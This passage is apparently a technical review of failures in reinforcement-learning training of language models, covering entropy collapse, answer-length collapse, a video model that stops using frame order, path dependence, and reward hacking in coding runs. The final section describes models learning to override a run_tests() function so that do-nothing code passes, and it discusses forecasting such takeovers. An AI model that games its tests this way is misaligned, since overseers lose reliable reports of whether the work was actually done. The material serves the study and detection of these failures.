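Only a narrow range of upper clipping limits is useful. With four updates per batch, He and colleagues prevented entropy collapse with limits of 0.25 and 0.265, but at 0.28 entropy rose sharply and accuracy did not improve. Cui and colleagues saw early gains at 0.28, followed by instability. With one update per batch, clipping has no effect, so changing the limit does nothing.

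Rounding can undo the benefit. Petrenko and colleagues show that storing log-probabilities in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, makes the measured probability ratios too high on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper limit too soon and penalized tokens hit the lower one too late, which lowers entropy. Computing the log-probabilities at full precision fixes the problem but uses some extra memory. With numerical fixes alone, their model completed 79% of the tasks in the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use apps.

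**Limiting high-covariance tokens.** Clip-Cov removes about one token in 5,000 from the update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the highest covariance but penalizes changes to their probabilities. Cui and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary GRPO and with GRPO using a higher clip limit, all with eight updates per batch. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

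| Model | GRPO | Upper limit 0.28 | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as GRPO's plateau, and its entropy curves were steadier than Clip-Cov's. However, it needed a different share of penalized tokens for each model size (0.2% for the smaller and 0.02% for the larger).

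Clip-Cov can also fail late in training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7B model trained with it solved 60.8% of MATH-500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the length limit, and the share with a boxed result had fallen from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every answer was wrong, most groups had zero advantages, so they contained no high-covariance tokens for Clip-Cov to remove.

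**Holding entropy at a target.** He et al. replaced the fixed entropy bonus with an adaptive one. Its coefficient rises by 0.005 after each step with entropy below the target of 0.2 and falls by the same amount after each step above it. The bonus applies only when entropy is at or below the target. This prevented collapse and improved accuracy in the run with four updates per batch, but entropy remained unstable, so they recommend it only for one or two updates per batch. They suspect that the bonus also makes unsuitable tokens more likely, because it covers the entire vocabulary.

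Other controllers avoid a separate bonus. *EntroPIC* (2025) changes the relative weight of rewarded and penalized answers, since rewarding answers tends to lower entropy and penalizing them tends to raise it. Petrenko and colleagues propose REPO, which adjusts the advantages, and ADAPO, which adjusts the clip limits. They report that with these methods, runs that make several updates per batch nearly match runs that make only one, and the model is easier to train on a new task afterward. But a team still has to choose the target entropy, and methods that change answer weights or advantages no longer optimize the reward alone.

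**Making one update per batch** removes the main factor that speeds up collapse without adding a term to the objective. He and colleagues used it for their final general-purpose models, along with the adjustable bonus. Progress per step is slower at first, and the method doesn't suit systems that generate answers and update weights at the same time, because some answers always come from an older model. Entropy still falls if the model's likely answers tend to be correct.

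A KL penalty is a poor substitute because it lowered accuracy in Cui and colleagues' runs, although it kept entropy stable. Returning to an earlier checkpoint when entropy drops doesn't remove the cause of the drop unless the team also changes a training setting.

### Convergence or collapse

Entropy should fall somewhat, because a model that has found a better method should use it more often. For many tasks, the best policy would always make the same choice. Low entropy is a sign of collapse only if the reward could still have improved.

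Entropy alone can't show that, but comparing runs can. We can tell that He and colleagues' run with four updates per batch had collapsed because the same model improved further on the same problems when they controlled its entropy. Within a single run, a team can look at the groups in which all answers earn the same reward. If most of these answers are correct, the model has probably learned those problems. If many are wrong and nearly identical, it has stopped exploring too soon.

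Stable entropy doesn't guarantee learning either. In the third version of Verma's coding agent, entropy was stable while the reward declined. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps without learning, probably because the tasks were too hard for the model.

No single entropy level is healthy for every run. Version 1 of the search agent started at 0.188, already below the 0.2 minimum that He and colleagues tried to maintain in their mathematics model. Verma therefore advises comparing entropy only between runs on the same task.

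### What the average hides

Average entropy gives every token the same weight, although only a few may decide which method an answer uses. Suppose 20 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are choices between approaches, with an entropy of 1 nat each, and the other 980 average 0.2 nats. The overall average is 0.216 nats. If the 20 choices become almost fixed, at 0.1 nats each, the overall average falls only to 0.198 nats.

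That loss of 0.018 nats would be easy to miss. Entropy fell by a similarly small amount when Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to agree with its own most common answers, but the model could solve fewer problems afterward.

Longer answers can cause the opposite error. If the original answer gains 1,000 tokens of routine calculation at 0.05 nats each, average entropy drops from 0.216 to 0.133 nats, even though the model still has the same choices. Teams whose models are writing longer answers should therefore also track entropy on a fixed set of decision points.

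High entropy can also come from wording alone. A model that is equally likely to write "So" or "Thus" has 0.69 nats of entropy at that position, even if it always continues with the same calculation. An entropy bonus rewards this kind of variation as much as a choice between two methods.

A team can measure differences in meaning by sampling several answers to each problem and counting the distinct results or methods, or the share of problems with at least one correct answer. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the seven-billion-parameter model trained with *DAPO* had the highest accuracy on MATH-500, 77.2%, when it always chose its most likely token. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved 92.6%, fewer than the models trained with KL-Cov (94.0%) and another method, EP-GRPO (94.8%).

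## Length collapse in PPO and in training on a single example

Verma's coding agent came to write answers of about four tokens. Any chart of mean length would have revealed this, but such a chart doesn't show the cause or whether the shorter answers are worse. In the first two cases below, a checker scored only the final answer, so the reward didn't depend on length. Length collapsed in one case because PPO's value model started out wrong, and in the other because bare guesses at a single problem earned full reward.

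### A value model that started out wrong

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the reasoning format, then trained it with PPO on competition mathematics. A correct final answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, with no KL penalty. As soon as PPO began, accuracy on AIME problems fell and answers became much shorter. The paper plots both declines but doesn't state how many steps they took.

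The team traced the problem to the common RLHF practice of starting the value model as a copy of a reward model. The value model should predict, at every position, the reward that the finished answer will earn. But the reward model was trained to score an answer only at its final token, and it tends to give lower scores at earlier positions, where the text is less complete.

PPO turns these predictions into advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

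$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the predicted reward before token $t$, $T$ is the length of the answer, and $r_t$ is zero except at the last token. Each $\delta_t$ measures how much the expected reward rises after token $t$. The setting $\lambda$, usually 0.95, sets the weight given to later changes.

Take answers of four tokens, half of them correct, so that the average reward is 0. An accurate value model would predict 0 throughout, and the average advantage of every token would be 0. Suppose the copied reward model instead starts at −0.8 and rises by 0.2 per token:

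| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward before the token | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Average $\delta$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average advantage | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Every token now seems better than expected, and the earliest tokens seem best. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted real advantages against token position, and concluded that it makes the model favor short answers.

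Suppose the prediction is −0.6 at some point in a long answer and would climb evenly to 0 over the next 1,000 tokens. If the model stops at that point, before the climb, and is right half the time, the average advantage of stopping is 0 − (−0.6) = +0.6. If it continues, each token raises the prediction by only 0.0006, and with λ = 0.95 these gains add up to an advantage of about 0.012. Stopping therefore has 50 times the advantage for the same average reward. Even if stopping halved accuracy to 25%, for an average reward of −0.5, its advantage would still be +0.1.

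With λ = 1, the small gains would add up to the full 0.6, and stopping would have no edge. The collapse therefore depends on both the wrong predictions and a λ below 1. (The paper also argues that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy's gradient, but this is strictly true only at λ = 1.)

### What the two repairs restored

The first fix is value pretraining. Before RL starts, the frozen policy writes answers, and the value model learns to predict their actual rewards from every position. After this, answer length no longer collapsed. Pretraining for 100 steps worked best, giving 30.1% on AIME after 100 steps of RL, compared with 20.6% for 50 steps of pretraining and 25.1% for 150.

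The second repair gives the value model and the policy separate λ settings. The value model's training target mixes the actual reward with the model's own later predictions, and λ controls the mix. The reward's share shrinks by a factor of λ per token, and *VAPO* (2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, notes that 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. With λ at 0.95, the value model would therefore learn almost entirely from its own predictions, including their errors, at positions more than 100 tokens before the end. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1.0 for the value model and used a lower λ for the policy to reduce noise.

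| Method, with an 8,000-token context | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4% | 66.7% |
| PPO with both repairs | 41.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 63.0% |

Value pretraining accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining third is harder to interpret because the AIME scores in the second row are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for a run with λ = 1.0 for both networks. If these scores come from the same run, that third is due to lowering the policy's λ, and the table has no result with both networks' λ at 0.95.

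*VAPO* later raised PPO's AIME 2024 score from 5 to 60 with the same base model and reported no crashes over several runs. It kept both repairs and raised the policy's λ for longer answers, but also added several unrelated changes.

### One geometry problem

GRPO has no value model, so it can't collapse in this way. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run in which training on a single problem did similar damage. The problem asks for an angle in a figure with parallel lines and takes several steps to solve. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rarely got it right, and some of its correct responses contained only a boxed "40", which the checker gave full reward.

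The researchers filled every batch with copies of this problem. At the paper's default settings, that is 1,024 answers to it per step.

| | Step 1 | Step 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 510.7 | 45.7 |
| MATH-500 | 65.0% | 48.4% |
| AMC | 39.8% | 25.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 30.7% | 21.9% |

Scores on AIME 2024 stayed near zero, and the changes on a fifth benchmark, Minerva Math, were within noise. Most of the fall in length came in the first 20 steps, before accuracy fell.

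GRPO amplifies such guesses in two ways. A single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, as in the earlier algebra example. The version of GRPO in this paper also averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a correct 10-token answer counts 50 times as much as one in a correct 500-token answer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) similarly derives that when two correct answers have the same advantage and similar starting probabilities, the shorter one is generally reinforced more strongly.

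Length probably fell before accuracy did because training directly rewarded skipping work, while accuracy suffered only on problems that the model couldn't solve without that work. A model that skips some of its working still gets many easy problems right. Even at step 58, the model solved nearly half of MATH-500.

Mean length is also less noisy than the AMC scores. With about 1,000 answers per step, it is typically accurate to within a few percent. The AMC scores are consistent with a test of 83 questions, on which the entire drop is from 33 correct answers to 21. If the length figures come from the training problem, part of the delay may also be the time the habit took to spread to other problems.

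The training reward would not have shown which runs damaged the model. Of ten runs, each on a different hard problem, three never produced a reward and barely changed the model. In the other seven, the training reward rose to at least 0.98, but the final MATH-500 scores ranged from 48.0% to 71.4%, compared with 64.0% before training. Four of these runs improved the model and three damaged it. All twenty runs on easy or medium problems ended above 64.0%.

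A length alarm would not catch every harmful run either. The same paper reports that training on hard problems can also make answers longer, and it attributes the growth to filler words such as "therefore" and "so".

Answers can become much shorter even when none of them earns a reward. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four problems it could not solve. Every advantage was zero, so only the KL penalty drove training. The model soon wrote answers of fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. The paper's plot tracks the shortest answers, so the average length may have fallen less.

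### Why RLHF usually lengthened answers

Before reasoning models, the familiar problem was that answers grew longer during training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from StackExchange (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). Answers got longer on all three.

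To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the team compared answers of similar length before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. Language models then judged the resulting answers against those from the model before RL.

| Data | Mean length in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
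|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as the learned reward, although the judges may prefer longer answers. The length-only reward produced WebGPT answers that averaged only 118 tokens, so longer output alone does not explain its performance.

Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the preference data by length removed that correlation, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original model had apparently learned mostly to favor longer answers. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length reduced the growth in length, but answers still ended up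 longer than before RL.

Without a learned reward model, answers grow longer for other reasons. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that RL lengthened answers even to problems the model had always solved. Those problems give GRPO no signal, so the lengthening must have spread from other problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports similar growth and attributes it to a loss that gives longer answers more weight. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but improved the reward only marginally.

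### When code training shortens answers

Some models write too much before RL starts. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models to predict what a program will do, first by imitating a stronger model's reasoning and then with GRPO. After the first stage, the model often repeated itself or failed to stop. During GRPO, average length fell while the mean reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8 out of 2, meaning accuracy rose from 30% to 90%. The share of answers that reached the 4,096-token limit fell from about 35% to 5%.

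Fewer answers ran to the token limit, which could explain a large part of the shortening. Even if the finished answers averaged 1,000 tokens throughout, this change alone would lower the overall mean from about 2,080 to 1,150 tokens.

Shorter answers can be harmless for code but cause problems on other tasks. In *SRPO* (2025), Kuaishou trained Qwen2.5-32B only on coding problems. Its coding scores improved even though it often left its thinking section empty, but its answers to mathematics problems were much shorter than after training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and adding code later scored higher than mixing the two from the start, with 44.3% against 40.5% on AIME 2024 and 38.7% against 35.1% on LiveCodeBench. A team that trains on code should therefore also track length on tasks that need long reasoning.

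### Telling collapse from efficiency

Mean length should be split by correctness. Wrong answers are often longer, so the overall mean can fall as accuracy rises, even if answers don't become more concise. Fatemi and colleagues found that on MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for correct answers and 11,519 for wrong ones. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% and neither average changed, the overall mean would fall by 24%, from about 6,720 to 5,120 tokens.

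A model has become more efficient if its correct answers get shorter and its accuracy on other problems holds up. Fatemi and colleagues came close to this by training the same model with PPO on eight MATH problems. On MATH-500, mean length fell from 4,842 to 1,965 tokens and accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. On AMC problems, length fell from 7,847 to 2,936 tokens and accuracy from 70.6% to 69.4%. The team chose checkpoints with short answers, so other checkpoints may balance length and accuracy better.

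The split can also reveal damage that the overall mean hides. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-4B for short answers. At first, answers got shorter without losing accuracy. Later, mean length rose again, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. On a chart of mean length alone, this rise would have looked like a recovery.

The share of answers cut off at the token limit helps identify why length fell. If that share falls along with mean length while accuracy rises, as in Tang and colleagues' run, the model is probably learning to finish within the limit. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same pattern under the direct-answer prompt, where its shorter answers fit the limit. If few answers reached the limit to begin with, the finished answers must be shrinking, and a team should read some of them.

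A third measure is the share of answers with no reasoning before the result. Mean length doesn't show this share, because a mean of about 500 tokens could come from answers that are all about that long or from an even mix of 1,000-token solutions and bare results. Counting empty thinking sections can overestimate it. In one of *SRPO*'s examples, the model left that section empty and worked through the mathematics problem in the answer itself.

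Dropping the reasoning does not always hurt performance. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), mean length fell sharply after about 70 steps because answers without reasoning were improving faster. On most of these tasks, commercial models also did worse when they had to reason explicitly. A team can check whether a task needs reasoning by testing the model with and without it. Tang and colleagues' model averaged 77.1% with reasoning but only 48.9% when made to answer directly, which was below the untrained model's 59.0%.

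These measurements need to continue beyond the first steps. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), the answers of a model trained with ordinary GRPO held their length briefly, then shrank steadily to almost nothing by the end of the run.

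## A video model that stopped watching, and when a penalty could still help

A team can measure entropy and answer length from a model's ordinary training answers, but neither shows whether the model is using the contents of its prompt. A model that answers questions about a video may be following the events, or it may be guessing from the question's wording and a few still images. Its answers can look the same either way, so a team has to alter the video and see whether the answers change.

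Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, ran such a test throughout the training of Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that takes video as well as text. Training used GRPO with a batch size of 512 and rewarded correct answers to questions about videos. In some runs, Xu added a penalty for answers that didn't depend on the order of the frames. Xu started the penalty at different times to see whether ignoring frame order becomes harder to undo once the model has learned to do it.

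### What the shuffle test measures

The test has 640 multiple-choice questions about the order or progress of events, with five options each. They come from NExT-QA, a set of questions about real videos, and do not overlap with the training questions. The model answers each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers agree. A model that picked at random on the shuffled video would score 0.2, and one that ignored frame order completely would score 1.

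Without a penalty, the score stayed at about 0.75 to 0.78 through step 16, then rose to about 0.91 by step 24 and leveled off. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps to the same level. The increase is about 90 of the 640 questions. Sampling error is about 3 points either way, so the rise is not noise. The timing is less informative, because the paper doesn't give the learning-rate schedule and a warm-up could have delayed the change.

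Xu describes the model before step 16 as sensitive to the video, yet shuffling the frames left about three quarters of its answers unchanged. Many of the questions probably don't depend on frame order. *Lost in Time* (2024) tested a strong video model, Tarsier-34B, on NExT-QA as a whole and found that shuffling lowered its accuracy by 0.5%. The model scored 79.0% with the full video, 71.3% with one random frame and 47.6% with no images. Other benchmarks have the same weakness. In *What Happens When* (2025), two models kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine video benchmarks when the frames were shuffled.

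A model that did use the video can also give an unchanged answer. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL on questions designed to require more than one frame. Shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 37 points on questions about how something changed, but by only 1 point on questions about speed. Accuracy on the speed questions was still 11 points higher with all the frames than with one. Qwen3-VL can therefore use frame order when a question depends on it, and it can use several frames without needing their order.

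The jump to 0.91 could mean that the model stopped following the order of events, as Xu concludes. It could instead mean that the model got better at recognizing what the frames contain, so that both of its answers were more often correct and therefore more often the same. Accuracy before and after step 16 would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports accuracy only for the plateaus.

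A longer experiment with the same base model shows how easily such controls can mislead. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained the model for 1,200 GRPO steps on synthetic videos of colliding objects. Its accuracy with no video rose from 17.1% to 27.6%. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the model may only have learned to always pick the same option, not to answer the questions without the video. Correct frame order gave it no measurable advantage before or after training. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B gained such an advantage from the same kind of training, so RL on video questions doesn't always teach a model to ignore order.

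### What the penalty rewarded

Xu's reward for an answer to the ordered video was

$$r = 0.9\,a + 0.1\,f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is correct and $f$ is 1 if it has the required format. The penalty indicator $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and also matches the model's answer to the shuffled video. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, was 0, 1 or 2. For answers in the right format, the rewards are:

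| Answer to the ordered video | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and different when shuffled | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, and the same when shuffled | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the penalty strength λ is 1 or more, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer that stays the same after the frames are shuffled. At λ = 1 the difference is only 0.1, but standard GRPO's scaling makes its size irrelevant. If seven of eight answers are correct and unchanged and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer gets the same +2.65 advantage as a lone correct answer in ordinary training. The penalty therefore trains the model to answer incorrectly on questions that don't depend on frame order. Any λ below 0.9 would have given correct answers a higher reward than wrong ones, but Xu did not test one.

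The plateau results are consistent with this problem. The last two columns can be calculated from Xu's figures for accuracy and for the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged.

| Penalty strength | Shuffle score | Accuracy | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 82% | 78% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 61% | 47% | 14% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 55% | 38% | 17% | 45% |

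Correct answers that depended on frame order, which the penalty was meant to encourage, rose from 4% to 17% of all answers, but wrong answers rose from 18% to 45%. Errors replaced about two thirds of the lost answers that had been correct and unchanged by shuffling the frames. Xu points out that accuracy fell less than the shuffle score and argues that the penalty removed inflated accuracy while leaving a core based on the video. Even at the highest penalty, though, more than two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same when the frames were shuffled.

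The penalty also used the same kind of shuffling as the test, so the model could have lowered its score by becoming less consistent between the two versions, without following events any better. Testing it with reversed videos or single frames would have helped check this.

### The same penalty at three starting times

For the timing experiment, Xu took three checkpoints from the run without a penalty and trained each for 50 more steps with λ = 1.

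| Penalty begun | Score without penalty at that stage | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 0.75–0.78 | 0.60 at the end |
| During the rise | between 0.78 and 0.91 | about 0.74–0.78 at the end |
| After the rise | about 0.91 | 0.78–0.88 throughout |

Xu concludes that a moderate penalty works best during a critical window before and around the rise. The earliest of these three starts gave the lowest score for the same amount of training.

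It is harder to tell whether the established habit was more resistant, because the late run started about 14 points higher. The early run fell by about 17 points and the late one by 3 to 13. The drops are closer when measured by the odds of an unchanged answer, which fell by a factor of about 2.2 in the early run and 1.4 to 2.9 in the late one, depending on which score in the late run's range is used. So the late run may have ended higher mostly because it started higher.

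Another of Xu's runs doesn't fit the rule that an earlier penalty is better. It had the same penalty, λ = 1, from step 0, yet its score climbed to about 0.89 before falling to a plateau of 0.67. The run penalized from a checkpoint just before the rise reached 0.60 within 50 steps. If the window alone decided the outcome, the run penalized from the start should have avoided the shortcut too. Xu reports one run per condition, apart from the repeat without a penalty, so variation between seeds could explain some of the difference.

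One reason a late penalty might work more slowly is that GRPO gets no signal from unanimous groups, in which every answer earns the same reward. Suppose the model gives a correct, unchanged answer to some question 80% of the time. In 17% of groups of eight, all the answers then earn the same penalized reward. If training has raised the 80% to 98%, this happens in 85% of groups. The same penalty therefore corrects a habit less once the habit has displaced its alternatives. A team could check for this by logging the share of unanimous groups, which Xu doesn't report.

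### Slower, impossible, or only on the surface

A behavior is locked in when a correction that would have prevented it no longer removes it at similar cost. People who say that a habit has locked in can mean that it is slower to undo, that it is impossible to undo, or that training has undone it only on the surface. These claims need different evidence. (Lock-in can also happen outside the weights, when a model's outputs become training data for later models.)

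Xu's timing runs give some support to the "slower to undo" claim. The results in *Countdown-Code* (2026) also favor prevention. There, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to cheat from example answers before RL began. Removing the cheating examples beforehand kept cheating near zero throughout RL, while penalties and other measures during RL brought it below 20%. However, this compares different remedies, not the same remedy at two times.

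In supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, the evidence suggests the opposite. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time, then on benign ones. The misaligned behavior disappeared within a few steps, regardless of how long the first stage lasted. But quick recoveries can be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar recovery that seemed almost immediate but came largely from a difference in answer length between the two datasets.

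None of these experiments shows that the habit is impossible to undo, and Xu's run with a constant penalty from step 0 counts against that claim. Its score fell from 0.89 to 0.67, below where it had started, with no change in the penalty. That run lasted 150 steps, while the late intervention had only 50, so the late run might also have come down with more training. The cases differ, though, because one model formed the habit under the penalty and the other formed it without one.

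A reversal may not last either. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes coding runs in which cheating declined and then returned. It returned sooner when the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, which suggests the model went back to cheating when honest solutions earned too little reward.

A model can pass the test that first revealed a problem and still differ from a model that never had it. Huang, Chen and Dong trained misaligned behavior out of models, then exposed models with similar scores to the misaligned data again. The behavior came back faster in models whose original misaligned training had lasted longer.

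Sometimes a different prompt brings back a behavior that further training seemed to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and misaligned answers to standard questions almost vanished. Such answers were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, though still only 0.41% of the total. The second stage had therefore removed most of the behavior, but not all of it.

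If the team saved a checkpoint from before the habit began, restoring it removes the need to undo the habit, as long as the team also changes whatever caused the problem.

### When the route affects the result

Lock-in is a special case of path dependence, which means that two models can end up different after the same final training because their earlier training differed. Xu uses the word "hysteresis" for the rise and fall at λ = 1, but only as an analogy. A real test of hysteresis would raise the penalty and lower it again, then check whether the model behaves differently at the same penalty strength on the way up and on the way down.

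*The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) reports a comparison closer to this, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without RL or a separate reward model. In the standard derivation, a higher value of its setting β pulls the model more strongly toward its starting point, though Pollanen describes a higher β as stronger alignment pressure. One group of Mistral-7B models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01. The other trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01.

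The score was the difference in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers, adjusted for length and averaged over three logic problems. Across five seeds, it averaged +0.29 for the direct route and −0.12 for the detour. A paired t-test gave p = 0.032, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which assumes less about the data, gave p = 0.0625. With five pairs, the Wilcoxon test cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, so it could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold.

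The larger problem is that the detour involved twice as much training, so the drop may come from the extra 200 steps rather than the higher β. A third group, trained for 400 steps at 0.01, would have separated these two effects. Three logic problems are also a very small sample, and Pollanen found that scores on individual problems could move in opposite directions.

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give a better-controlled example that also includes RL in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly trained one-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, and continued its pretraining on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety-related text. Both versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, after which their scores on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability differed by only about one point.

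The team next used GRPO to train both versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy. But the refusal rate fell 16.9 points in the version with web text and 6.1 points in the version with safety text, averaged over three seeds. The reward had nothing to do with refusals, and the tests before RL did not indicate that one model's refusal rate would fall so much more than the other's.

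The protected version also refused more harmless requests, so its training history had preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than better judgment. The effect may be small in fully trained models. In a parallel experiment with DPO, the advantage fell from 9.1 points to about half a point when the 500 million tokens made up 0.0125% of earlier training instead of about 1%.

Differences of this kind can outlast a long period of identical training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on the same two tasks in opposite orders, then gave both the same 50,000 updates. Their average accuracies ended at 98.5% and 98.3%, but their internal representations still differed and they disagreed on about 3% of images. Mutlu notes that this doesn't show the difference is permanent.

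## When reward hacking takes over in coding runs

Xu needed a shuffled copy of every clip to find out whether a model was ignoring the video. Coding tasks allow a more direct check, because a team can run each program against tests that the model can't alter. A program that earns full reward but fails those tests is a hack. Researchers have used this check to track hacking from when it first appears until it dominates a run, and to ask how much warning a team would have had.

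### Overwriting the tests

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems. They deliberately left a flaw in the grading. The model was told in its prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but if its answer defined a function with that name, Python ran that function instead of the real tests. A function that did nothing counted as a pass, and hacks earned the same reward as honest solutions.

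In an earlier version of this experiment, the model hacked in every observed run after about 80 to 100 steps of 256 answers each. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of answers, or about one answer every four steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, even though the function had a different name there. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still overwrote the function.

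If the odds of a hack grew at a constant rate and hacks reached half of all answers at step 90, they would have made up only 2% of answers at step 40. A team that closely monitored only the first few dozen steps would have missed the takeover.

Hacking also displaces real solutions. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems with three flaws in the test program. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. In *Countdown-Code*, the true reward plateaued for two models and dropped for two others when cheating began.

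A team whose complete tests are too slow to run on every answer could run them on a sample. With 100 sampled answers per step, the measured pass rate would usually be within 10 points of the true one, which is accurate enough to show a fall from 49% to 12% as it happens.

### Simulating a run before it starts

*SimHack* forecasts hacking before training begins. The study includes 325 recorded runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B under 33 training recipes, which differed in settings such as the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate. The runs produced more than 19 million answers and took about 9,000 GPU hours. Most runs had the flaw that lets a model overwrite the tests. Twenty had a second flaw, which gave full reward to any program that passed the examples printed in the problem, so the model could memorize their outputs.

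The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Wong and colleagues instead count a run as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers. If 35% of answers are hacks, 25% are correct and the rest fail, the run meets the second definition but not the first, so onset steps from the two papers are not directly comparable.

For each problem, the simulator tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other answers, starting from the shares measured before training. At each simulated step it draws answers from the current shares, gives them GRPO-style advantages and updates the shares. For correct answers and for hacks, it keeps an offset $\Delta$, which records how far training has raised the logarithm of that share relative to the share of other answers. Without a smoothing term, the update is

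$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\,\Delta_t+\eta\,b_t$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The simulator calculates $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the batch, using weights fitted to real runs. The first term amplifies changes that training has already made to this problem's answers. The second can start a change from nothing, including when the successful hacks in the batch were on other problems.

Suppose the untrained model solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, and earlier steps have raised the offsets to 0.5 for correct answers and 2.0 for hacks. The relative weights are then $0.20\,e^{0.5}=0.330$ for correct answers, $0.01\,e^{2.0}=0.074$ for hacks and 0.79 for the rest. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the shares in the second row below.

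| | Correct | Hacking | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% |
| Before this step | 27.6% | 6.2% | 66.2% |
| After this step | 27.8% | 8.8% | 63.4% |

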